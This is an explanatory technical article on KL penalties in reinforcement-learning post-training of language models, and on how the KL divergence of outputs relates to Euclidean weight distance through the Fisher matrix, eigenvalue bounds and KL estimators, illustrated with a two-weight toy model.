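# How KL Penalties on a Model's Outputs Relate to Distance in Weight Space

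## What a KL penalty measures and what weight distance measures

Developers usually build a large language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to follow instructions or solve problems, and much of that work now uses reinforcement learning (RL). The model writes responses, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and an optimiser changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-reward responses more likely. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the reward comes from a model of human preferences, and reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) when a program checks the answer.

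Training of this kind often includes a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a frozen earlier copy. The penalty measures only how close the two models' outputs are, not how close their weights are. People commonly describe it as keeping the model close to where it started, but whether it also limits how far the weights move is a separate question.

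### The KL-regularised objective

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response y gives the probability of the whole response to a prompt x, written π(y|x). In reinforcement learning (RL), a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) treated a language model as a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the response as the action. They used RL to change the weights θ of a copy of a pretrained model, and kept the original unchanged as the reference policy, π_ref.

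The quantity that such training maximises is

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the reward, and E is the average over training prompts and responses sampled from the current policy. The coefficient β is zero or greater. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret β as setting how much extra reward is needed to justify a given departure from the reference.

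The KL divergence is the average log-ratio between the two sets of probabilities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ], summed over all responses y

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. Suppose the model can produce only two tokens, "yes" and "no". The reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and after training the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The log-ratio is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.588 for "yes" and ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.609 for "no". Weighting each log-ratio by the policy's probability and adding the results gives a KL divergence of 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609, or about 0.368 nats.

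If the two distributions trade places, the answer becomes 0.511. The textbook author Nathan Lambert therefore calls "KL distance" a colloquialism, since KL lacks the formal properties of a distance (Lambert, *Regularization*). Still, KL is zero only when the two distributions agree (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*). It also grows slowly near zero. Moving "yes" from 0.50 to 0.55 gives a KL of 0.005 nats and moving it to 0.60 gives 0.020, so doubling the shift quadruples the KL. The Fisher matrix, the standard tool for converting between KL and weight changes, is based on this pattern.

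The order of the two distributions affects what the penalty discourages. Because the average runs over the policy's own samples, the penalty is large where the policy favours responses that are unlikely under the reference, and mild where the policy stops giving responses that the reference gives. If the reference answers in a certain style 10% of the time, and the trained policy never does but keeps the relative probabilities of all other responses the same, the KL is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105 nats, while the KL in the opposite order is infinite.

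### Per token, per response, and on which prompts

A KL figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per token or per response. The KL of a whole response is the sum of the KL at each token position, averaged over responses sampled from the policy. A policy with a KL of 0.01 nats per token from its reference therefore has a KL of 10 nats over a 1,000-token response.

In one task, Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to write 24-token continuations of story excerpts, with a target KL of 10 nats, or about 0.42 nats per token. The same 10 nats can come from small changes to the token probabilities throughout a long response or from large changes within a single sentence.

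Software follows both conventions. Lambert's example code sums the log-probabilities of a response under each model and subtracts one total from the other, which gives a per-response figure. In Zhang and colleagues' formulation, GRPO, an RL algorithm widely used for reasoning models, evaluates its KL term at each token and then averages over the length of the response. For the same pair of models, the two logged numbers differ by a factor of roughly the response length. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes token-level implementations that give the reward at the end of the response and spread the penalty across its tokens. This can cause confusion, but it doesn't change the total. In each case the program estimates the KL from sampled responses, because summing over every possible response is infeasible.

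What a KL penalty measures depends on the prompts as much as on the unit. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) writes the objective as an average over N training prompts, so a run on mathematics problems penalises divergence only on those problems. The penalty does not directly cover how the model answers a question about tenancy law, and any restraint there has to come from the same weights producing both answers. The average can also hide large changes on individual training prompts. For example, if ninety-nine prompts show no change and one has a KL of 100 nats, the mean is 1 nat.

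### Why developers adopted the penalty, and why some dropped it

The penalty predates large language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a small recurrent network on melodies and then used RL to make its tunes obey rules of music theory. They kept a fixed copy of the network and penalised KL divergence from it. The rules did not fully describe good music, and the researchers did not want RL to overwrite what the network had learned from real melodies or to make its output monotonous.

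Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and gave more specific reasons for it. Their reward model had been trained on text from the original model, so its scores were reliable only for similar text. The penalty also acted as an entropy bonus, which rewards variety. In the story tasks, where people judged only style, the KL term encouraged coherence and relevance. Korbak and colleagues later made the point about variety more precise. If one response has the highest reward, a policy that maximises reward alone puts all its probability on that response, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. All of these reasons concern what the model writes rather than its weights.

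The coefficient β does not determine the KL by itself. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values. They fixed β at 0.1 or 0.03 for their summarisation tasks. For the story tasks, they chose a target KL and used a controller that raised β when the KL was above target and lowered it when the KL was below, by at most 2% per update.

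Most RLHF implementations still include the penalty as of 2026, according to Lambert, typically with a small fixed β. His lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* cites a value of 0.05 in open-instruct, an open-source training library. Many reasoning models are trained without the penalty. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attributes this to longer RL runs, in which developers want the policy to explore, and to rewards that are harder to exploit than a learned model of human preference. The developers of GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, removed the term from their reasoning RL "to accelerate RL improvement" (*GLM-5* (2026)). (Their loss function does contain a β, set to 2, but it bounds a mismatch between the training and sampling software and does not involve a reference policy.) In work on TMax, a recipe for agents that operate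 a computer terminal, Lambert and collaborators found that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on β = 0.

Other papers report that removing the penalty harmed training. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training without the penalty easily collapsed, and a β of only 0.0001 was enough to prevent it. This is a very weak constraint, since a KL divergence of 10 nats lowers the reward by only 0.001. The authors suspect that the result may be specific to their task. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a model to write database queries. At β = 0, the model's entropy, a measure of the variety in its outputs, fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps. A schedule that began at β = 0.005, dropped to 0.001 at step 40 and reached zero at step 80 avoided the collapse. Both results come from particular tasks, and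 in both the benefit was stable training. Neither paper measured the weights.

Some developers replace the reference policy during the run with a more recent checkpoint, and the logged KL then leaves out everything that happened before the reset. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that such resets gave better RLHF results than either a fixed or a falling β. Training software can also log the KL when there is no penalty on it, so a logged value is not evidence that a penalty was limiting the KL. Lambert shows a run of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with β = 0, in which the KL from the starting model rises and then fluctuates while the reward increases.

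### Weight distance

Measuring the change in the weights takes no prompts and no sampling. Subtract the reference weights from the trained ones, number by number, and the result is the weight change:

Δ = θ − θ_ref

Its usual size is the Euclidean or L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

‖Δ‖ = √(Δ₁² + Δ₂² + Δ₃² + …)

Unless stated otherwise, "weight distance" means this norm. Unlike KL, it is a true distance, the same in both directions. Computing it requires two models with the same architecture, so that each weight in one has a counterpart in the other.

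The norm reduces billions of weight changes to a single number, so very different changes can have the same norm. If all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model move by 0.00001, the norm is about 0.84. It is the same if one weight moves by 0.84 and the rest stay put, though the effects on the model are unlikely to match. The norm also depends on how many weights there are and how large they were to begin with, so it often helps to divide by ‖θ_ref‖ and report the relative change.

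### From outputs back to weights

To compute the penalty, a program runs both models on the same response and compares the probabilities they give to its tokens. The weights affect the penalty only through those probabilities. A developer who wanted to limit weight movement directly could subtract from the reward a term such as λ‖θ − θ_ref‖², which grows as any weight moves away from its reference value. The KL penalty contains no term of this kind.

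The best possible solution to the objective makes the same point. With rewards r and coefficient β, the ideal policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Both Ziegler and colleagues and Korbak and colleagues give this result. It specifies a distribution over responses and is silent on weights. If two settings of the weights both produced π*, one near the starting point and the other far away, the objective would rate them equally.

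The penalty can therefore limit the weights only through their effect on the outputs. In the simplest form of training, each step adds η∇J to the weights, where η is the learning rate and ∇J is the gradient of the objective. The penalty contributes −ηβ∇KL to that step, and the size of this term depends on how strongly the outputs respond to each weight. The penalty soon opposes movement in directions that change the outputs sharply, but it has no effect in directions that leave the outputs unchanged, however far the weights move. It also has no effect at the very start of training, when the policy and the reference are identical and the KL is at its minimum.

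The question "does a KL penalty keep the weights close?" combines three questions. The first is whether any two models with a small KL between them must also have a small weight distance. That is a mathematical claim, and a single counterexample would refute it. The second is whether KL gives a decent estimate of ‖Δ‖ for the models that fine-tuning produces, which are only some of the mathematically possible ones. Only measurements on trained models can answer this. The third is whether the weights would have moved further if β had been zero. Answering that takes pairs of runs that differ only in β. For instance, a short run with a low learning rate could leave both the KL and the weight distance small without a penalty, so the KL might predict the weight distance quite well even if the penalty had no effect on it.

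The relationship between KL and weight distance matters to people who merge models. Some developers train several specialised versions of a model and then combine their weights into one, as Lambert notes of Cohere's Command A. The simplest method interpolates between two checkpoints, using θ_ref + αΔ with α between 0 and 1. The KL between the two endpoints is not enough to predict how the interpolated model will behave. An engineer who has only a KL value from a training log needs the guarantee or, failing that, a reliable prediction. An engineer choosing β in the hope of getting checkpoints that merge well needs the causal answer. Someone who has downloaded two public checkpoints knows Δ exactly but still has to work out its effect on the outputs. Developers can also combine skills without relating KL to weight distance. The final stage of GLM-5's training used the log-ratio between earlier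 checkpoints and the model being trained as its learning signal, which compares outputs directly.

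## Converting a KL value into a weight distance with the Fisher matrix

For small weight changes, a formula from statistics links the two distances. If Δ is the weight change and F is the Fisher matrix of the starting model, then

KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

The Fisher matrix F has one row and one column for every weight, and its entries measure how sensitive the output probabilities are to each weight and each pair of weights. F and the weight change Δ are enough to estimate the KL. Estimating the distance from the KL is harder, because the KL is a single number and Δ has billions of entries. The formula gives only a range of possible distances, which is very wide for large networks.

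A model with two weights that answers "yes" or "no" is enough to show most of what happens. Its logit, the raw score it turns into a probability, is the product of the weights, z = w₁w₂, and the probability of "yes" is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In the reference model both weights are 1, so z = 1 and p = 0.731. The product is a crude stand-in for a deep network, in which each layer acts on the output of the one before.

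### Why KL grows with the square of a small change

The derivation starts from the score, s(y), which is the gradient of log π(y|x) with respect to the weights. It has one entry per weight. After a small change Δ, the log-probability of the response y changes by about

Δᵀs(y) + ½ ΔᵀH(y)Δ

where H(y) is the matrix of second derivatives of log π(y|x).

The score averages to zero over the model's own responses. The probabilities sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero. Each gradient is the probability times the score, so the sum of the gradients is the average score. In the two-weight model, raising the logit by a small amount ε raises the log-probability of "yes" by 0.269ε and lowers that of "no" by 0.731ε. These changes cancel when weighted by the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which are 0.731 and 0.269.

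This is why the KL has no first-order term. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, give the same reason geometrically: KL reaches its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, and the slope at a minimum is zero. (They study changes to a model's inputs, but the algebra is the same for weights.)

Differentiating the sum of the probabilities a second time gives the other fact that the derivation needs:

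−E[H(y)] = E[s(y)s(y)ᵀ] = F

The entry of F for weights i and j is the average product of their scores. Since every score has mean zero, F is the covariance matrix of the scores.

With the reference first, KL(π_θ ‖ π_θ+Δ) is minus the average change in log-probability over responses sampled from the reference. The score term averages to zero, and the H term gives ½ΔᵀFΔ.

The RL penalty puts the trained policy first in the KL, so the average runs over the trained policy's responses. Their probabilities are roughly π(y|x)(1 + Δᵀs(y)), so the score term no longer cancels. It contributes ΔᵀFΔ and the H term contributes −½ΔᵀFΔ, which again gives a total of ½ΔᵀFΔ. The order of the two distributions therefore affects only third-order and higher terms. When w₂ moves from 1 to 1.1, the KL is 0.00095 nats with the trained policy first and 0.00097 with the reference first, and the formula gives 0.00098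 for both.

ΔᵀFΔ is the average of (Δᵀs)², which is the variance across responses of the change in log-probability. The KL of a small update is half that variance. The square root of ΔᵀFΔ is the Fisher norm, which measures a weight change by its effect on the outputs.

Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, carry out this derivation for language-model policies and bound what it leaves out. The error comes from F changing between the old weights and the new ones. If F changes at a limited rate, the error is at most proportional to ‖Δ‖³, so halving Δ divides the quadratic term by four and the bound on the error by eight. (They write the error as an integral of the change in F, which is exact only when the logits are linear in the weights. In a full network the curvature of the logits adds another term, also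 of third order.)

They also hold fixed the distribution of partial texts on which the model predicts its next token, although a changed policy would write different texts. This simplification doesn't affect the second-order result, because the KL at each partial text is already second-order, so a first-order shift in which texts occur adds only a third-order amount.

The quadratic regime is the range of changes over which the formula predicts the KL well. Its size in a real model has to be measured. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) found that the formula's typical error was 0.04% for small random changes to single components of a one-billion-parameter model.

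### The Fisher matrix of a language model

A language model computes one logit per token in its vocabulary and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. For such a model the Fisher matrix takes a more concrete form, which Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization*, give for classifiers in general:

F = E[ Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J ]

The factor J is the Jacobian of the logits, with one row per token and one column per weight. Multiplying it by Δ gives u = JΔ, the change in every logit.

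The middle factor, diag(p) − ppᵀ, converts logit changes into KL. Here p is the vector of next-token probabilities, and diag(p) is the matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal. For a logit change u, the product uᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)u is the variance of the change across tokens drawn from p. Raising every logit by the same amount gives zero variance and adds no KL, because a uniform shift doesn't change the softmax output. Changing the logit of a very improbable token also adds almost no KL. With only two tokens, the factor reduces to p(1 − p), where p is now the probability of one of them. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.0099 when p is 0.99. When one token has nearly all the probability, the logits can therefore shift noticeably while adding little KL.

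The outer E averages over the positions where the model predicts a token. The formula for the matrix uses no labels or rewards, so unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate it, as Kim and colleagues point out.

Only the first derivatives of the network appear in F. The second derivatives, which describe how the logits curve as the weights change, drop out because the slope of the KL with respect to the outputs is zero at the starting point. The first-order term vanished for the same reason.

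In the two-weight model, J is the pair (w₂, w₁). At the reference weights (1, 1), all four entries of F equal 0.197. Raising both weights together changes the logit, but raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves it unchanged to first order, so the second direction is flat.

The point (10, 0.1) has the same logit as (1, 1) and therefore the same outputs, so the KL between the two models is exactly zero even though their weight distance is about 9.04. Their Fisher matrices are very different. At (10, 0.1) the Jacobian is (0.1, 10), and the entry of F for w₂ is 19.7, compared with 0.197 at (1, 1).

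The table compares the actual KL of several moves, with the trained policy first, with the formula's estimate from F at the starting weights.

| Move | Weight distance | Actual KL (nats) | ½ΔᵀFΔ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) to (1, 1.1) | 0.10 | 0.00095 | 0.00098 |
| (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1) | 0.14 | 0.0040 | 0.0039 |
| (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.9) | 0.14 | 0.00001 | 0 |
| (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) | 9.04 | 0 | 6.45 |
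| (10, 0.1) to (10, 0.2) | 0.10 | 0.067 | 0.098 |

Raising w₂ by 0.1 gives a KL penalty about 70 times as large at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1). The model's outputs are identical at these two starting points, so logging them would not reveal this difference beforehand.

The formula also fails in both directions. For the long move to (10, 0.1), it predicts 6.45 nats when the true KL is zero. The weights that give identical outputs lie on the curve w₁w₂ = 1, which soon leaves the straight line along the flat direction at (1, 1). In the last row, the formula overestimates the KL because p(1 − p) falls from 0.197 to 0.105 as the logit rises from 1 to 2, so the later part of the move adds less KL than F at the start implies.

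### Matching F to the KL figure

F and the KL must both be measured per token or both per response. The score of a whole response is the sum of its token scores, and the cross terms between positions average to zero because each token's score has mean zero given the text before it. The Fisher matrix of a response is therefore the sum of the matrices at its positions. For a 1,000-token response, both K and F are about 1,000 times their per-token values, so the distance estimate is the same in either unit. Combining a per-response KL with a per-token F would overstate the distance by a factor of √1000, or about 32.

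The prompts have to match too, because both F and the KL depend on which prompts the average covers. Suppose the two-weight model gains a third weight, w₃, which starts at zero and alone sets the logit for legal questions. If the training prompts contain no legal questions, the row of F for w₃ is all zeros, and w₃ can move any distance without affecting the measured KL. If 1% of the prompts are legal questions, the diagonal entry for w₃ is 0.0025. Moving w₃ by 0.4 then adds 0.0002 nats to the average KL, while the KL on legal questions is 0.02 nats.

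The final layer of a language model has the same property on a larger scale. It multiplies a weight matrix by h, the vector that the rest of the network computes from the text. In Melo and colleagues' formula for this layer, a weight change U affects the KL only through the product Uh. If the vectors h on the training prompts have no component in some direction, the final-layer weights that multiply that direction can change without affecting the KL on those prompts.

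Drawing new prompts of the same kind matters much less. Ji and colleagues measured the trace of F, the sum of its diagonal entries, at 154 checkpoints from the pretraining of the open model Pythia-1B. On a fresh batch of similar inputs, the trace rose and fell in nearly the same way, with a rank correlation of 0.997 between the two sets of measurements.

### From one KL value to a range of distances

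Turning K into a distance requires the eigenvalues of F. Any symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which multiplying by the matrix only scales a vector by a factor λ, the eigenvalue. The Fisher matrix has no negative eigenvalues, since ΔᵀFΔ is a variance. Moving a distance d along an eigenvector gives a KL of ½λd² nats, so steep directions have large eigenvalues and flat directions have eigenvalues at or near zero.

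Every weight change is a mixture of these directions. Its cost must lie between what the same distance would cost in the flattest direction and what it would cost in the steepest:

½ λmin ‖Δ‖² ≤ K ≤ ½ λmax ‖Δ‖²

Rearranging gives the range of distances that fit a given KL:

√(2K/λmax) ≤ ‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/λmin)

Suppose K is 0.02 nats and F has eigenvalues 4 and 0.0001. The weight distance can then be anywhere from √(0.04/4) = 0.1 to √(0.04/0.0001) = 20, because the weight changes with a KL of 0.02 form a long, thin ellipse around the reference. This assumes that the quadratic formula still holds 20 units away, which would need checking for a real network.

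The lower limit is easier to use than the upper one. Kim and colleagues study the largest KL that any weight change of length ρ can cause, which is ½ρ²λmax in the quadratic regime. They search for the steepest direction with power iteration. They start from a random change, compute the gradient of the KL there, rescale it to length ρ, use it as the next change, and repeat. Each round needs one gradient computation and no stored matrix. With an estimate of λmax, an engineer who sees a KL of K can calculate roughly the minimum distance the weights moved.

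The upper limit on the weight distance depends on the Fisher matrix's smallest eigenvalue, and if that is zero there is no upper limit. At (1, 1), the two-weight model's Fisher matrix has eigenvalues 0.393 and 0, so a KL of 0.001 nats implies that the weights moved at least 0.07, with no maximum.

The estimate for a change in a random direction lies between the limits. Over all directions, a change of length ‖Δ‖ produces an average KL of ½‖Δ‖² times the mean eigenvalue λmean, which is the trace of F divided by the number of weights. Solving for the distance gives √(2K/λmean). Training does not move weights in random directions, so this is a baseline for comparison and may be a poor prediction.

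### Fisher eigenvalues in large networks

The width of this range depends on the eigenvalues of F. *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* (Karakida, Akaho and Amari, 2018) analyses them for fully connected networks with random weights and M units per layer, in the limit of large M. The mean eigenvalue shrinks in proportion to 1/M, while the largest grows in proportion to M. Such a network has on the order of M² weights, but at most on the order of M eigenvalues stay above any fixed threshold. The paper describes the space of weights as "locally flat in most dimensions, but strongly distorted in others".

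Making such a network ten times wider multiplies the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the mean by 100. For a given KL, the typical distance in a random direction then grows tenfold relative to the distance in the steepest direction.

Unlike a fine-tuned language model, these networks are untrained, and the main analysis uses a squared-error output instead of a softmax. Karakida and colleagues say this second difference adds only a factor at the output layer. A later paper, *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* (2019), notes that the theory covers statistics such as the mean and the maximum but does not derive the whole spectrum.

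Ji and colleagues divided the language model Pythia-1B into 144 components, each an attention head or an MLP block (the two kinds of processing unit in a transformer), and estimated the Fisher spectrum of each component at all 154 checkpoints. The inputs were strings of nested brackets, and they scored the positions where the next token was a closing bracket. They measured each weight change relative to the typical size of the weights in the same matrix, so a change of 0.1 means a tenth of that size.

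At the end of pretraining, a typical attention head had a Fisher trace of about 0.1 spread over 2.1 million weights, so the mean eigenvalue was about 5 × 10⁻⁸. Adding random noise to every weight in such a head, typically a tenth of the weight's size, would produce a KL divergence of only about 0.0005 nats per position.

The spectrum had no gap between steep and flat directions. Ji and colleagues computed an effective count of the eigenvalues above a threshold. Each tenfold reduction in the threshold, down to one millionth, multiplied the count by about four, and the next two reductions multiplied it by 6.7 and 8.4. For a typical head, their figures imply an effective count of roughly 4,000 directions above one millionth, or about 0.2% of the total. The smallest values their method returned were around 10⁻⁹, but the true minimum could still be zero, because 32 steps of an approximate method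 cannot distinguish a tiny eigenvalue from an exact zero.

The Fisher trace of every component also fell during pretraining, by a median factor of 9.4, and rose again late in the run. A drop of that size makes the random-direction distance for the same KL about three times as long, so an F measured at one checkpoint may give the wrong distance at another.

These figures come from one model and one synthetic task, and they treat each component separately. The Fisher matrix of the whole model also has entries linking weights in different components, so there can be more flat directions, in which a change in one component offsets a change in another.

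Exact zeros can also come from the sample of text. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) points out that the number of non-zero eigenvalues in a Fisher matrix estimated from n examples is at most n times the number of classes. For a model with 7 billion weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, any estimate from fewer than 70,000 token positions, or seventy responses of 1,000 tokens each, must contain exact zeros. In practice, far more text is needed, because Melo and colleagues note that most of the probability at each position typically sits on fewer than 100 tokens. Counting only those tokens raises the requirement to about 70 million positions. Even unlimited text would not remove every zero, because transformers have symmetries that let the weights change without affecting any output.

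Published spectra of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, can't substitute for the spectrum of F because the Hessian contains an additional term. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) writes the Hessian as the Gauss–Newton matrix, which for a softmax model has the same JᵀWJ form as F, plus a term that reflects the network's own curvature and can be positive or negative. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimated the Hessian spectrum of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model and found extremely large negative eigenvalues, which a Fisher matrix cannot have.

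The Lanczos method, which Ji and colleagues used, can measure the right matrix without storing it, because it needs only the product of the matrix with a series of vectors. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) computed such products for the Gauss–Newton matrix over 10 million tokens. One random starting vector was enough to resolve the spectrum, and the main constraint was the number of Lanczos steps.

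### A published bound on weight movement, and its assumption

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, use the upper limit to argue that small KL steps keep the weights close in RLVR. Their Proposition 3.2 concerns one update from θ to θ + Δ. If the KL between the new policy and the old is at most K, and F is at least μ "on the update subspace" for some μ > 0, then for sufficiently small K

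‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ) · (1 + o(1))

where o(1) stands for a correction that vanishes as K goes to zero. This is the upper limit derived above, with μ in place of λmin.

To prove the bound, the KL is expanded as ½ΔᵀFΔ plus a remainder of at most C‖Δ‖³, for some constant C. The assumption about μ gives ‖Δ‖² ≤ ΔᵀFΔ/μ, which bounds the remainder in terms of the Fisher norm. When the update is small enough, the remainder is small compared with ½ΔᵀFΔ, so ΔᵀFΔ is at most about 2K and the bound follows.

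The mathematics is sound, but the bound's usefulness depends almost entirely on the assumption about μ. If the update subspace is the whole weight space, the assumption fails whenever F has a zero eigenvalue. If it is only the line along the actual update, μ is just ΔᵀFΔ/‖Δ‖², and the bound repeats the formula it came from. To use the bound for prediction, one has to specify the subspace before the update and measure the smallest curvature within it.

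Zhu and colleagues do not measure μ. They say measuring curvature directly in large reasoning models is computationally prohibitive, so they instead use what they call principal weights, the entries that are largest in a low-rank approximation of each weight matrix. These are meant to mark the steep directions, but the bound depends on the flattest direction in the subspace, and principal weights provide no information about it.

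There is also a tension with the rest of their theory, which holds that RLVR updates favour low-curvature directions. If that is right, the updates go where μ is small and the bound is loose. For small updates, the KL would still limit the Fisher norm whatever the value of μ, but the Euclidean distance could be large.

The "sufficiently small" condition is also strict. To keep the cubic remainder small, the proof requires ΔᵀFΔ to be at most μ³/(16C²). With μ = 0.0001 and C = 1, an arbitrary choice for illustration, K would have to be no more than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ nats. The bound may hold for much larger K than the proof guarantees, but in a very flat direction the quadratic term is so small that higher-order terms soon exceed it.

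Zhu and colleagues also give a single-layer version of the bound, which uses the curvature that remains after the other layers have compensated as well as they can for the change to that layer. If we treat each weight in the two-weight model as a layer, this remaining curvature is exactly zero because a change in w₂ can offset a small change in w₁, so the single-layer bound gives no limit.

The proposition limits how far the weights move in one step, measured from the current policy rather than the frozen reference, so the limits can add up over a run. If each of 1,000 steps has a KL of at most 0.000001 nats and μ is 0.01, each step can move the weights by at most about 0.014, and the whole run can move them by up to about 14.

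### How strongly the penalty pulls on each direction

Near the reference, the same formula gives a KL gradient of FΔ, so the penalty adds −ηβFΔ to each training step, where η is the learning rate.

Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the pull is βλ times the distance already moved. The penalty acts like a set of springs, one for each eigenvector, with stiffness βλ. Take the earlier eigenvalues of 4 and 0.0001, and let ηβ be 0.01. With no reward acting, the penalty would halve a displacement in the steep direction in about 17 steps. In the flat direction this would take about 690,000 steps, and with an eigenvalue of zero it would never happen. A penalty on ‖Δ‖² would pull equally hard in every direction. (The natural gradient removes the unevenness in another way, by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of F.)

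If the reward has a constant gradient g along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, it balances the KL penalty at a displacement of g/(βλ). Doubling β halves this displacement in every direction, as long as g stays the same and the quadratic approximation holds. The displacement also depends on λ, which can differ between directions by many orders of magnitude.

Plain gradient steps do not move the weights along a direction with exactly zero curvature on the training prompts, with or without a KL penalty. The reward depends on the weights only through the outputs, and the score of every response that the model can produce has no component along such a direction. The policy gradient therefore has no component along it either, however noisy the gradient is.

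In the two-weight model, very small plain gradient steps leave w₁² − w₂² unchanged for any reward and any β. Its value is 0 at (1, 1) and 99.99 at (10, 0.1), so this kind of training cannot move between these points, even though the KL between them is zero. The pair is a counterexample to any general guarantee that a small KL implies a small weight distance, but it is not evidence that training produces such pairs.

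Zhu and colleagues trained with AdamW, a version of Adam, which does not follow the plain gradient but rescales each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size. At (10, 0.1) the plain gradient is 100 times larger for w₂ than for w₁ and has no component in the flat direction. Adam's first step would move both weights by about the same amount, and its component in the flat direction would be about 70% of the step's length. The KL penalty does not reverse that part of the movement.

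## Measuring both distances and testing the conversion on a trained model

Anyone who has both checkpoints can test the Fisher formula on them. The test takes four steps: estimate the KL, measure the weight change Δ, compute the formula's prediction ½ΔᵀFΔ, and repeat the KL measurement on models partway between the two checkpoints. None of the steps requires storing the Fisher matrix.

### Estimating the KL

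The choice of prompts comes first. Training prompts show the divergence that the penalty acted on, while other prompts show how far the outputs moved elsewhere. All four steps should use the same texts.

A script that keeps both models' full next-token probabilities can compute the KL in both directions from one pass over the text. The two values agree to second order, so a clear gap between them suggests that the change is too large for the formula. In the earlier yes/no example, they agree closely when the probability of "yes" moves from 0.50 to 0.55, but not when it moves to 0.90.

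Training software usually works from the sampled token alone. Let r be the reference's probability for that token divided by the policy's. Three estimators are common:

k1 = −log r

k2 = ½(log r)²

k3 = r − 1 − log r

The average of k1 over the policy's samples is the KL by definition. The extra term in k3, r − 1, averages to zero, so k3 is unbiased too. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) notes that k3 is often preferred for its lower variance. The k2 estimator also has lower variance but is biased because it approximates a different divergence (*Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, 2023).

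The table shows all three estimators for the yes/no example, with a reference probability of 0.5. Each entry gives the mean and the standard deviation of a single sample.

| "Yes" under the policy | True KL | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 ± 0.0998 | 0.0050 ± 0.0005 | 0.0050 ± 0.0007 |
| 0.90 | 0.368 | 0.368 ± 0.659 | 0.285 ± 0.337 | 0.368 ± 0.674 |

For the small change, one k1 sample has a standard deviation 20 times the KL. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the KL takes about 40,000 samples with k1 and two with k3. In general, the variance of the log-ratio is about twice the KL (see the previous section), so k1 needs about 2/(Kε²) samples for a relative error of ε, where K is the KL. For the large change, k3 no longer has this advantage, and k2 underestimates the KL by 23%.

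A test done after training can avoid this noise by summing over the whole vocabulary at each position. Training code rarely does this because it takes too much memory, but an offline script can process one text at a time. The script can also shorten the sum by keeping only the likeliest tokens and lumping the rest together. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) did this with the 64 likeliest tokens. Using the full vocabulary gave a KL only 0.3% higher in the median case, but at least 11% higher in one case in twenty.

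Measuring very small KL values also requires a precise output layer. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format that most models use, the possible logit values are 0.0625 to 0.25 apart, according to Felicio. Rounding logits to multiples of 0.125 can add as much as roughly 0.001 nats to the KL between two slightly different models, so the final layer should run in 32-bit precision.

The KL in a training log can be accurate while the penalty does nothing useful. Shah and colleagues point out that software can either subtract the KL estimate from the reward or add it to the loss and differentiate it, and that an unbiased estimate can produce a biased gradient. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, using k1 and k3 each in the reward and in the loss. The table lists their results alongside the average gradient in the yes/no example at 0.55, where the true gradient of the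 KL with respect to the logit is 0.0497.

| Estimator and placement | Average gradient in the example | Outcome in training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.0497 | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | Instabilities |
| k3 in the reward | −0.0003 | Collapse |
| k3 in the loss | 0.0500 | Stable |

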